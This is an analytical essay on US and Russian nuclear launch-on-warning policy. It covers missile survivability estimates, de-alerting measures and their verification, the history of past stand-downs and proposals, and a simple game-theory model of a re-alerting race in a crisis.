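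The physicist Richard Garwin took the opposite side from Odom that winter. In an article in *International Security*, he considered launch under attack as a remedy for the Minuteman's vulnerability, and the National Security Archive reports that he saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence. Fred Iklé, a former head of the US arms control agency, had called the posture "accident prone" in the 1975 meeting. He criticized it again in *The Washington Post* in June 1980, three weeks after a faulty chip caused American screens to show missiles that did not exist.

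Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy provided for planned options to launch vulnerable ICBMs on warning, but did not make it policy to use those options. Reagan's directive similarly kept the option but said not to rely on it irrevocably, which was meant to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would use it. The directive also required the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning, since they could be recalled.

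A Pentagon report in 1981 cast doubt on whether the missiles could have launched in time. In one scenario, only three and a half minutes passed between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on the American command system. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order. A threat to the leadership is perhaps the best reason to launch early, but it also makes an early launch much harder. Until the Reagan administration improved the command system, the option to launch early deterred such an attack mainly to the extent that Soviet leaders overestimated it.

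### How many silo-based missiles would survive?

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists 400 American ICBMs with one warhead each. Suppose Russia aims two warheads at every silo, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). About 16 missiles would be left, and the number would rarely be below eight or above 24.

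The attack would use 800 warheads, about half of those on Russia's ballistic missiles, to destroy 384. If Russia could not be sure the 50 spare silos were empty and had to hit them too, it would need another 100. The total of 900 would be slightly more than all the warheads now on Russian ICBMs.

The attack would leave the submarines almost untouched. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten American missile submarines are usually at sea with about 90 warheads each, or 720 to 900 in total. Four or five are in their patrol areas and ready to fire, and the rest could reach full alert within hours or days. Using the lower total, the United States would have 736 warheads to retaliate with if it rode out the attack and 1,120 if it launched every ICBM in time. Waiting would therefore reduce its retaliation by about a third, but a leader who would be deterred by 1,120 warheads would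 almost certainly be deterred by 736.

Uncertainty about a prompt launch also makes less difference when submarines are counted. An attacker who saw a 10% chance of a prompt launch would expect to face about 774 warheads instead of 736, an increase of 5%.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and the number of surviving missiles depends heavily on it. The table shows how many of the 400 would survive at other values.

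| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | One warhead per silo | Two per silo | Three per silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 60% | 160 | 64 | 26 |
| 70% | 120 | 36 | 11 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| 90% | 40 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

Accuracy has a large effect on that chance. If an explosion destroys a silo within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance c of the target, a working warhead succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^((R/c)²). An 80% chance requires R to be about one and a half times c. Halving c would raise the chance to 99.8%. Doubling c would lower it to 33%, and 179 missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo.

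Better accuracy does not help a missile that breaks down on the way. Suppose the warheads never miss but one missile in ten fails. Then 40 silos escape if both warheads aimed at each silo travel on the same missile, but only about four escape if they travel on different missiles.

The first explosion at a silo can also destroy the second warhead or throw it off course, an effect planners call fratricide. If fratricide stopped half of the second warheads, 48 missiles would survive instead of 16. If it stopped all of them, 80 would survive.

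In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated each attack 10,000 times and got higher figures. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one Russian warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile, which put three or four warheads on each silo. They believe they overstated the damage because they assumed that no Russian missile failed and no warhead disrupted another.

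The first result implies that each warhead had about a 49% chance of destroying a silo. If every warhead had been that effective, the all-out attack would have left only about 42 missiles. The extra warheads must have been much less effective, probably because many were the smaller ones that submarines carry. Public information isn't enough to tell whether 16 or 102 is closer to the truth, but in either case the submarines at sea would carry at least seven times as many warheads.

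Montoya and Kemp also answer Odom's question about targets. They estimate that covering Russia's silos and its missile, bomber and submarine bases would take 300 of the 400 ICBM warheads, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out attack, Russia would have used the weapons at those sites, so the roughly 102 surviving American missiles could cover the other targets. Their argument works well for the attack they describe but is weaker for one with 800 warheads, because Russia would then have held back about half of its force and some of its silos might still be worth hitting.

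The New START treaty, which limited deployed American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, warned that each country could then add hundreds of warheads within weeks. If Russia aimed a third warhead at every silo, the number of surviving silos would fall from 16 to about three, a small loss compared with the force on submarines. Adding American warheads to the silos would make a bigger difference. The United States has 800 ICBM warheads, half of them in storage. If it loaded them all and then rode out an attack by the same 800 Russian warheads, it would lose 768 warheads instead of 384. The silos would therefore become a more tempting target.

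### If the submarines or the orders fail

All of this depends on the submarines staying hidden. If Russia could destroy half of the submarines at sea, the United States would have about 376 warheads to retaliate with if it waited and 760 if it launched before impact, so launching early would roughly double its retaliation. If Russia could destroy all of them, the United States would have 16 warheads if it waited and 400 if it launched in time, not counting those on any bombers that escaped, and launching on warning would be close to essential.

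Montoya and Kemp see no evidence that submarines are becoming vulnerable, and they note that the United States could restore the option to launch before impact if that changed. This is a good reason not to keep the option for a threat that may never appear. But the plan assumes that the United States would notice the threat in time, and a country that learned to track submarines would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret.

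Lost communications would make surviving warheads less useful. If an order had only an even chance of reaching the forces after an attack, 736 surviving warheads would deter no better than 368 that were sure to receive it, at least if the attacker thought in averages. Launching early avoids this problem only if the command system can act before the attack reaches it.

James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed another way to protect the order. A president who receives a warning could give a delayed order, which he called "decide under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the president would choose which forces should retaliate and when. The order would stand if the president died or lost contact, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. Phillips's conditional launch code follows the same principle but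 relies on bomb alarms to confirm the attack.

A delayed order would address much of the threat to the leadership, because submarines could carry it out after an attack, but it would not save the missiles in the silos. The danger is that somebody fakes a convincing attack, waits for the order and then cuts communications before the president can cancel it. Falcone and colleagues reply that a false attack would leave other means of communication working. Their reply is more reassuring about a computer fault than about an enemy who is also attacking communications.

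### Why Russia has more to lose by waiting

ICBMs carry about 56% of the warheads on Russia's long-range ballistic missiles, compared with 29% for the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 126 Russian ICBMs in silos and 198 on vehicles. Its estimates imply that the silo-based missiles carry about 334 warheads and the mobile ones about 558.

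If the United States fired two warheads at each silo, each with the same 80% chance of success, Russia would have about five silo-based missiles left, carrying some 13 warheads. The attack would need only 252 warheads. Russia's mobile missiles are hard to find once they disperse, and about 64 warheads would survive on each submarine at sea. But Chambers and colleagues note that in peacetime Russia keeps most of its mobile missiles in garrison and most of its submarines in port, where an attacker can find them.

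Suppose a surprise attack caught Russia with a quarter of its mobile missiles dispersed and two submarines at sea, and destroyed everything in garrison or port. About 281 of roughly 1,600 warheads would survive. Launching the silo-based missiles in time would more than double that, to about 602. If Russia instead had several days to disperse all its mobile missiles and send 11 submarines to sea, about 1,275 warheads would survive without any launch on warning. The option to launch on warning is therefore most useful to Russia against a surprise attack in peacetime. In a long crisis, when leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm, Russia could disperse its forces and need this option less.

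American long-range conventional weapons and missile defences make Russian officials worry about whether their forces would survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Missile defences add to this worry because the United States could hope to intercept a larger share of 281 warheads than of 1,275.

Chambers and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They think the missiles in garrison and the submarines in port show that Russia isn't particularly worried about a surprise attack. That may be right, but a government that expected to launch before impact would also have less reason to pay for constant patrols.

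### The study that Congress required

In 2018 the House of Representatives asked for a study of the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack in American plans. After a compromise with the Senate, Congress asked more generally about giving the president more time to decide. The Pentagon gave the study to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. Chambers and colleagues there interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises. They acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective.

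They found that prompt use of nuclear weapons could help the United States in three situations:

- After an enemy had used nuclear weapons in a regional war, a quick response might persuade it to stop.
- If an enemy was about to use nuclear weapons, a strike might destroy some of them first.
- If an attack threatened American nuclear forces or the command system, the president could use the forces before losing them.

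Only the last of these is launch on warning. The first, which Chambers and colleagues considered the most likely, would allow hours or days to respond. Submarines and bombers could act in that time even if every ICBM took a day to prepare. The second could leave only minutes, but it means striking before the enemy has fired. Much of the benefit that Chambers and colleagues claim for prompt use therefore doesn't depend on being able to launch before impact.

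For the last situation, they argued that the option deters Russia because its planners cannot count on destroying the ICBMs, or on controlling what happens next if an American president has only minutes to decide. They judged a massive attack on American forces the least likely of the three situations, but the one with the worst consequences.

The study identified four ways to relieve time pressure. The United States could gain time through better warning, or use the available time better by preparing advisers. It could also reduce the need for a quick decision, for example with forces and communications that can survive an attack, or with conventional weapons that can hit some of the same targets. Finally, it could give up prompt launch in some or all circumstances.

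A mobile ICBM would have been the most direct way to make the land-based force less vulnerable. The Obama administration considered one to increase decision time but chose to replace the Minuteman with another silo-based missile. Chambers and colleagues thought that adding a mobile version now would be costly and politically difficult, though they wanted to preserve the option.

Some defenders of prompt launch believed that giving it up would weaken deterrence, worry allies and remove an option that a president might need in an extreme case. They thought a secret change of policy would probably leak, so the United States could not count on keeping its enemies uncertain. They also thought critics overstated the danger of a mistaken launch, since officers had caught every past false alarm before it required a president's decision, and that making missiles slower to launch could start a race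 to make them ready again in a crisis. In their view, relations with Russia and China had become too poor to take these risks.

### Do submarines already deter?

Critics reply that the submarines make the option unnecessary. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) asks what leader would strike the United States first and gamble on surviving when American submarines could destroy any attacker. The Biden administration partly agreed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which stated that American forces could withstand an initial attack and did not need to launch under attack to respond credibly. According to Montoya and Kemp, three former heads of Strategic Command, Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have argued for abandoning the policy.

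Montoya and Kemp add that the United States would retaliate against a real attack whether or not it could launch early, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This argument is persuasive if an attacker is sure that the president and the communications will survive, but an attacker who doubts it might still fear an early launch. Montoya and Kemp also point out that launching early would not stop warheads already in flight, although it might destroy missiles that Russia had held back.

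McDonnell wanted the government to compare the risk of a surprise attack with the risk of a mistaken launch, which he said the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had failed to do. A rough comparison can start from the fault-tree model of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, which gave a median yearly risk of 0.9% for a mistaken launch by either country. If the American option to launch before impact accounted for only a tenth of that, it would have to prevent about one deliberate attack every 1,100 years to offset the risk, assuming that the two wars would be equally destructive. Even that may be hard to achieve, because the option would prevent an attack only if hundreds of warheads on submarines did not deter the attacker but a few hundred more on ICBMs did.

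Chambers and colleagues suggest that a Russian leader well into a nuclear war might decide that a massive exchange was coming anyway and strike first to limit the damage. Such a leader would care a great deal about whether the American silos would be empty by the time the strike landed. By then, however, the United States would probably have sent more submarines to sea and dispersed its bombers, so it would have less need to launch on warning. The fighting would probably also have damaged its warning sensors, making any warning harder to trust.

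## How could missiles be made slower to launch?

Crews can make missiles slower to launch by opening a switch in the silo, removing a part, storing the warhead elsewhere or leaving a submarine unprepared to fire. These are forms of de-alerting, which means lengthening the time between a decision to launch and the launch. An attacking missile arrives within about 30 minutes, so even a delay of two or three hours rules out launching on warning. Since 1991 the United States and Russia have de-alerted bombers, short-range weapons and missiles they planned to scrap. They still keep most of their silo-based missiles ready to fire within minutes.

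Longer delays are useful because a crisis lasts longer than an alarm. If crews can restore the missiles in half a day, a government could order them to do so when a crisis begins, and the missiles would be ready again before a false alarm a week later. A delay of several weeks would have outlasted the Cuban missile crisis.

### Which launches a measure prevents

The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes three ways a missile could be launched when it shouldn't be. In a mistaken launch, the president gives the order because of a false warning. In an accidental launch, a system fault fires the missile. In an unauthorised launch, someone deliberately fires it without the president's order, perhaps an officer with access to the codes or an outsider who has broken into the control system.

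Podvig (2006) explains in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that mistaken launches are the hardest to design against. An unauthorised attempt would probably look different from a proper order, so engineers can anticipate it and design safeguards to block it. During a false alarm, however, officers and leaders follow the same procedures as in a real attack. Launch codes and rules that require two people to act together offer no protection if the president is mistaken.

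Other measures prevent mistaken launches but not unauthorised ones. On 23 October 2010 a launch centre at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Blair pointed out that the crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch attempt during that time. Keeping a safety switch open in each silo would have guarded against such an attempt, unlike a presidential promise to ride out attacks.

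### Switches, lids and warheads

Every Minuteman silo already contains a safety switch that can stop the missile from launching. Maintenance workers use it to protect themselves whenever they enter a silo. They turn a key and pull out a lock pin, which opens a circuit so that a launch command can't ignite the first-stage motor. Officers in the launch centre, several miles away, can still monitor the missile but can't fire it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) recommends leaving the switches set to prevent launch.

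To reverse the change, a team must visit each silo. Blair, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated that a team would need an hour to prepare and travel, then an hour and a half at each silo, mostly to wait for a security plug in the entrance hatch to open. The drive to the next silo would take about nine minutes. Blair assumed two teams for every ten missiles, so each team would visit five silos. The first missiles would be ready after two and a half hours and the last after about nine.

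In 1994, US Strategic Command gave a much longer estimate of about four days for its 580 missiles. The number of teams can explain most of the difference. Blair assumed 90 teams for 450 missiles. At the same pace per team, ten teams working round the clock would need four days for 580. A government could therefore lengthen the delay by keeping fewer teams, although a rival would have trouble confirming the number.

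The rival would also struggle to confirm that the switches were open, because they are underground. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a 2008 book chapter, Blair expected only "a modest degree of verification", which would build confidence over time.

According to Blair and colleagues, Russian experts thought Russia lacked room to store large numbers of warheads, so they considered removing or replacing parts of the missile or silo. Crews could remove the battery that runs the missile's guidance system in flight, or the device that generates high-pressure gas to swing open the silo's massive lid. Without that device, they would need a large crane at each silo. They could also replace the missile's pointed nose cone with a flat-faced cover, which would shelter the warheads but prevent the missile from flying.

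Blair and colleagues did not say how long these three changes would take to reverse. Replacing a battery might take little longer than resetting a switch, while the time needed for the lids would depend on how many cranes were available. Inspectors could check any of these changes. Between visits, electronic seals could send an alert over an encrypted satellite link if somebody had put a part back.

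Richard Garwin suggested piling 20 metres of earth on each silo lid, which bulldozers would need some hours to clear (*De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, 1997). Sensors in the mound would send a coded signal every minute or so to confirm that it was undisturbed. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), a weapons laboratory study, compared the cost and effectiveness of several ways to monitor silo doors.

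Removing the warheads takes the longest to undo. Blair and colleagues estimated the delay at weeks. They expected satellites to detect the work and inspectors to confirm it under the START I arms treaty. That treaty and its successor, New START, have expired, so the United States and Russia would have to agree on new inspections first.

Where warheads are stored after removal affects both how long a launch would take and how easily an enemy could destroy them. In 2008 Blair proposed keeping them near the missiles but not on them. Half of the 450 Minuteman silos would hold unarmed missiles and the other half would hold their warheads. Each of 11 submarines would carry missiles in 11 tubes and warheads in another 11. With 143 bomber warheads stored at air bases, the United States would have a reserve of about 500 warheads, spread too widely for an enemy to destroy easily. Crews would need days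 to weeks to put the missile warheads back on.

Moving all the warheads to a few depots would lengthen the launch delay to weeks or months and give the best protection against theft. But a country that had secretly kept a few weapons ready could destroy the other's whole stockpile. Blair therefore wanted every stored warhead counted exactly, and at least the five major nuclear powers taking part, before any country completed the move.

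### Garages and submarines

Russia's mobile missiles can fire from inside their garages, because the roofs slide open and the launcher tilts the missile upright. Altering the roofs would force crews to drive out before firing, but this might delay a launch by only minutes. Blair and colleagues also suggested disabling the launcher in a way that would take at least some hours to repair. Such changes are harder to verify on mobile missiles than on those in silos. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* points out that monitoring which reveals a mobile launcher's position could make it easier to attack.

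In 1997 about half of the American submarines at sea were travelling to their launch stations on "modified alert", a state of lower readiness. Their crews needed about 18 hours to reach full alert because they first had to complete tasks such as removing flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues proposed keeping most submarines in that condition and eventually lengthening the delay to at least 24 hours. American crews could lengthen it by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board, but Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the vessel. In a 2008 chapter, Blair proposed a simpler method, sending Trident submarines on patrol without electronic devices called inverters on their launch tubes. Fitting the inverters would take about 24 hours.

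These delays do less to prevent a mistaken American launch than the same delays in silos would, because a president has little reason to hurry missiles that an enemy can't find. They would mainly benefit Russia, which would have less reason to fear a sudden attack from nearby waters. But Russia would have to take the delays mostly on trust. Sandia judged it extremely hard, if not impossible, to monitor the readiness of submarine missiles without making the submarines more vulnerable.

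Keeping submarines farther from their targets can help in two ways. Submarines out of range would have to sail closer before they could fire, and sailing 1,000 nautical miles at 20 knots takes about two days. Submarines within range but far from the other country's coast could fire as quickly as before, but their missiles would take longer to arrive, which would give the other side's leaders more time. Giving leaders more time was the change that helped most in the fault-tree model.

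Garwin noted that keeping submarines out of range of their targets could be difficult, because missiles carrying fewer warheads fly farther, which might leave no large area of ocean out of range. He proposed bolting ballast in place of the missing warheads. He also designed a way to check a submarine's position. The other country would request a check on a particular submarine, which would rise to communication depth within 30 minutes and relay a coded signal to several satellites. Differences in the signal's arrival time at each satellite would locate the submarine to within a few kilometres at worst, which would be accurate enough for patrol areas hundreds or thousands of kilometres across. Garwin conceded that revealing the position even occasionally created a vulnerability that needed more study.

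The table compares the main measures. Where it lists all three kinds of launch, the measure prevents them only while it remains in place.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Launches it prevents | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switches pinned open | Half a day to four days for the whole force | All three | To a modest degree |
| Gas generators removed from silo lids | No published figure; needs a large crane | All three | Yes, with inspections or electronic seals |
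| Silos covered with earth | Hours | All three | Yes, with sensors in the mounds |
| Warheads in neighbouring silos or tubes | Days to weeks | All three | Yes, with close cooperation |
| Warheads in depots | Weeks to months | All three | Yes, but the count must be exact |
| Mobile launchers disabled | At least a few hours | All three | Hard to do without revealing positions |
| Submarines on modified alert | About 18 hours in 1997 | Mistaken; delays the others | Almost impossible without exposing the submarine |
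| Submarines out of range | Depends on the distance; often days | Mistaken; delays the others | Possibly, by satellite |
| Launch on warning dropped from war plans | Hours to days | Mistaken only | Hardly at all |

Submarines offer weaker protection against unauthorised launches because the crew that would have to be stopped also prepares the missiles. Blair and colleagues cited a CIA warning that some Russian submarine crews might be able to fire without codes from Moscow. An 18-hour delay would give commanders time to notice and intervene, but would not physically stop such a crew.

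### Changing the plans

A government can also change its war plans without changing the hardware. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to delete launch on warning from its plans as well as opening the safety switches. It argues that the option creates the need for high alert, and that without it nobody would have to put the missiles back on alert in a crisis. Two retired generals, James Cartwright of the United States and Vladimir Dvorkin, who had headed the research institute of Russia's missile forces, made a similar appeal to both governments in a New York Times article. Wright (2015) describes the article in *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk*.

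Podvig objects that such a decision leaves the missiles just as able to launch. If the sensors reported a large attack, a frightened leader could reverse the policy immediately. This objection is strong against a simple promise, but weaker if planners remove the targets and procedures. Blair estimated that restoring the targets would take many hours and restoring the procedures many days. The switches and the change of plan also work better together, because the switches stop a leader from reversing the policy during an alarm, and the new plan removes the military's reason to close the switches when a crisis begins.

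A rule of waiting for a nuclear explosion before firing, as in Phillips's scheme of splitting the launch code, would delay a launch only by the remaining flight time of the attacking missiles. It would prevent a launch based on sensors alone. But a leader could abandon the rule in a moment, and a rival could not confirm that it existed. The rule also would not stop a crew or hacker who never intended to follow it.

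Podvig himself proposed keeping all forces off alert most of the time without letting anyone else know when. Crews would regularly bring the missiles back to readiness, so an attacker could never be sure of catching them unprepared. A country could do this alone, without a treaty or an announcement. The method of taking missiles off alert would have to be invisible from outside, which rules out cranes and mounds of earth. Podvig did not specify a method because he thought doing so would require secret knowledge of the command systems.

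Garwin had taken nearly the opposite view, that taking missiles off alert helped only if the other side could reliably tell when crews were putting them back on alert. He wanted each country to feel safe enough to stand its missiles down, which required evidence about the other. Podvig wanted instead to stop a country from launching its own missiles by mistake, and an open switch prevents that even if no foreign inspector has seen it.

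Podvig is right about the switch, but his scheme protects a country only while its missiles are off alert. A government would be most tempted to keep them on alert throughout a crisis, when a leader is also most likely to believe a false alarm. The scheme would work best in peacetime, or if the government had decided in advance to keep the missiles off alert in a crisis too.

### The stand-down of 1991

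The largest de-alerting so far took a few days. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush followed General Butler's advice and ordered American bombers to stand down. Some had been ready for decades to take off within minutes. Crews unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, along with the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines. Maintenance crews took the Minutemen off alert within two days by using the missiles' safety switches.

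The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded about a week later. He ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and confined the rail-based missiles to their garrisons. Both countries also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons. Bush had avoided negotiating over these because he thought lengthy talks would only keep them in service.

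These events show that de-alerting can be fast and that one country's action can prompt another's. They are weaker evidence of whether a government would de-alert missiles it wants to keep, because the Minuteman IIs and the Poseidon missiles were already due for elimination under START I. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, Karas (2001) calls taking such missiles off alert deactivation, a first step towards scrapping weapons that planners no longer need. De-alerting in his stricter sense applies to weapons that are still in the war plan and may legitimately be re-alerted.

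The bombers are a better precedent because both countries kept them, and American bombers can still be armed and airborne within 24 hours. But the main danger in a false alarm comes from missiles, and the newer missiles stayed on alert.

Other governments later made similar changes. Britain announced in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would need days of notice to fire, instead of minutes. NATO lengthened the time needed to ready its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists these steps and finds that none proved destabilising. That is encouraging, though no nuclear crisis on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had tested the new arrangements.

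### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. American missiles would instead point at open ocean. Britain made the same agreement with Russia a month later, and in 2000 the five major nuclear powers declared that none of their weapons was aimed at any state.

Detargeting did almost nothing to slow a launch. Blair and colleagues reported that commanders could reload the real targets within seconds. Detargeting might send an accidentally launched American missile into the sea, but a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. A launch ordered by mistake would be no less dangerous, because the officers carrying out the president's order would load the targets first. Strategic Command accepted detargeting because it changed so little.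 In a document that Kristensen and McKinzie quote, the command described it as easy to reverse, with "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

More ambitious plans stalled. In the early 1990s the American military studied about 100 de-alerting ideas and reportedly carried out some of them, but the details remain secret. At a summit in Helsinki in 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by the end of 2003 they would deactivate the missiles that the START II treaty was to eliminate. The agreement depended on START II, which Russia abandoned in 2002 after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. In April 1999 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the department had considered and rejected several de-alerting options because it doubted that they could be verified or would be safe in a crisis.

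### Promises and proposals

George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticized high alert as candidates, but neither acted on that criticism as president. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) says a key reason was military leaders' concern about a race to put missiles back on alert. Obama's pledge to work with Russia on taking weapons off alert appeared on the White House website in early 2009 and disappeared after a few months. His 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept nearly all U.S. ICBMs on alert.

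By 2015 his administration was claiming progress anyway. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States had "reduced the alert status of our nuclear arsenal". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published a letter asking him and the defence secretary what he meant. The government's report to the conference had listed the conversion of ICBMs to single warheads and the practice of aiming missiles away from other countries. Single warheads make the silos less attractive targets, but neither measure gives a president more time to decide whether to launch.

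Proposals from outside government have differed mainly in who should move first and how far they should go. In 1997 Blair and colleagues proposed that the United States start alone by opening the Minuteman safety switches and storing the warheads that most threatened Russian silos. It would keep up to 576 warheads hidden at sea. They expected Russia to follow, because it stayed on alert for fear of the warheads that would go into storage. They thought most of the work would take a year or two.

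Kristensen and McKinzie preferred a five-phase plan, beginning with talks and presidential statements and ending with a treaty that covered all strategic forces. The first reductions would remove the warheads from two-thirds of the Minuteman IIIs and from all of Russia's ageing SS-19 missiles. At 2012 force levels, this would have cut the number of missiles on alert from 446 to 185 in the United States and from 159 to 127 in Russia.

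Kristensen and McKinzie also calculated what would happen if every weapon were off alert and one country then launched a surprise attack. About 88 American or 37 Russian warheads would probably survive in their silos. If Russia fired its 37 at American cities, they could cause more than 115 million casualties. They concluded that the threat of such retaliation would be enough to deter a first strike, even without counting submarines.

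In 2015, a Global Zero commission chaired by Cartwright proposed that the United States and Russia drop launch on warning immediately, take 20% of their forces off alert within a year and the rest within ten years. More than 75 former officials, commanders and security experts backed the plan. An earlier Global Zero report, also led by Cartwright, had called for giving leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat.

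The early stages of such a plan would do little about false alarms on their own, because a president who launched the remaining 80% of the missiles by mistake would still start a nuclear war. Podvig also calculated that if each side kept 500 warheads on alert, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike than with the forces of 2005, so Moscow would have as much reason as before to launch on warning. The commission's immediate change of plans therefore matters much more than taking the first 20% of missiles off alert.

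The second stage of the commission's proposal was a global agreement that no nuclear-armed state would put its weapons on high alert. China had no weapons on alert in 2015, so the agreement would have required no change from it then. It would now have to give up the most obvious military use of its satellites and the quick-firing role of its new silos.

The serving head of American strategic forces publicly rejected Cartwright's advice within weeks (Bradley, 2015, *U.S. Strategic Forces Commander Pushes Back Against Calls to Downgrade Alert Status*). *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018), Global Zero's alternative to the Trump administration's 2018 posture review, later proposed taking the Minuteman III missiles off alert and retiring them over ten years, cancelling their replacement, and keeping submarines 24 to 72 hours from readiness. The Air Force is instead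 going ahead with the replacement, the Sentinel.

Other countries have made the same case at the United Nations. The General Assembly passed non-binding resolutions on operational readiness in 2007, 2008 and 2010. A working paper for the 2015 treaty conference (United Nations, 2015) asked the nuclear powers to lower their alert levels and report on them every year. Regular reports would at least have made it harder to present single-warhead missiles as slower to launch.

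The Pentagon's 2026 strategy review is the latest official chance to change the American posture, but reports of its August preview mention no plan to make the missiles slower to launch.

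## Would slower missiles make a crisis more dangerous?

Slower missiles could make a crisis more dangerous if the country that returned its missiles to alert first could then destroy most of the other's ability to retaliate. A country has little reason to hurry if plenty of its warheads would survive such an attack. The United States meets that condition as long as its submarines stay hidden and can receive orders, and Russia meets it by a smaller margin.

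### The re-alerting race

Suppose the United States and Russia have both made their missiles slower to launch, and a crisis begins. American leaders, fearing an attack, order crews to make the missiles ready again. Russian intelligence detects the work. Russian leaders cannot tell whether it is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so they order their own crews to do the same, which begins what is called a re-alerting race. The side that finishes first will have some hours or days when it can strike the other's missiles before they are ready to launch. Its leaders may be tempted to attack before that advantage disappears.

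Kathleen Bailey and Franklin Barish of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, made this case in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (1998). They predicted that each country would try to restore its missiles faster than the other and might cut corners on safety. Neither would know whether the other meant to stop short of war. They also thought that the United States might hesitate to restore its missiles for fear of provoking an attack, and that an enemy who expected this would have more reason to strike first. Hesitating would prevent a race but leave the United States behind. In both cases, the danger depends on what happens to a country that falls behind.

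Thomas Karas of Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, was more sympathetic to slowing the missiles. He compared the two countries to gunslingers at a poker table who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns, but they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth fighting over. Karas wanted both countries to need about the same time to restore their missiles, without either becoming much more vulnerable in the meantime.

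Those conditions are hard to meet with such different forces. Russia's silo-based missiles carry between two and three warheads each on average, and America's carry one, so restoring the same number of missiles would give Russia more warheads. But the United States could put its bombers back on alert in days, faster than Russia could refit warheads it had removed from its ICBMs. Karas found no measure that convincingly met all his criteria, which also included cost and visibility. He also warned that if nuclear war seemed further off, a country might think it safer to start a conventional war, or to seize territory before its rival could respond.

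The Obama administration accepted the main objection in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. It kept the missiles on alert because making them slower to launch might give an enemy "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

Opponents of de-alerting often compare the race to the start of the First World War. Christopher Ford explains the comparison in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010). Germany's war plan required victories before Russia's slower army was ready, so once one power mobilised, the others felt they had to follow. But no government in 1914 had anything like missile submarines, which can stay hidden and destroy the enemy's cities even after a government's other forces have been defeated.

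### Restore or wait

In a small example, each country can either restore its missiles or wait. The table shows the expected harm to each country on an invented scale that combines the chance of nuclear war with the damage it would do. Higher numbers are worse. The American figure comes first in each cell.

| | Russia waits | Russia restores |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | 1, 1 | 20, 2 |
| United States restores | 2, 20 | 5, 5 |

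These figures assume that few weapons would survive an attack by the country that finished restoring first, so a country that falls behind suffers a harm of 20. A country that restores alone suffers a harm of 2, because restoring raises tension and makes a mistaken launch possible. If both restore, each suffers a harm of 5.

A country that is sure what its rival will do should do the same, because waiting is better if the rival waits (a loss of 1 instead of 2) and restoring is better if the rival restores (5 instead of 20). If it thinks there is a chance p that its rival will restore, its expected loss is (1 − p) + 20p if it waits and 2(1 − p) + 5p if it restores. Restoring is better once p is above 1/16, or about 6%, so two countries that would both prefer to wait could end up in a race because each slightly distrusts the other.

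If hundreds of warheads would survive at sea, striking first would gain the faster country little, so the harm from falling behind might be 3 instead of 20. Neither country would then have a reason to race, because each would be better off waiting whatever its rival did. Its harm from waiting would be 1 instead of 2 if the rival also waited, and 3 instead of 5 if the rival raced.

With the other figures unchanged, a country has reason to race only if its loss from falling behind would be more than 5. If the loss would be 6, it should restore only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. If the loss would be 10, a 17% chance that the rival will restore is enough.

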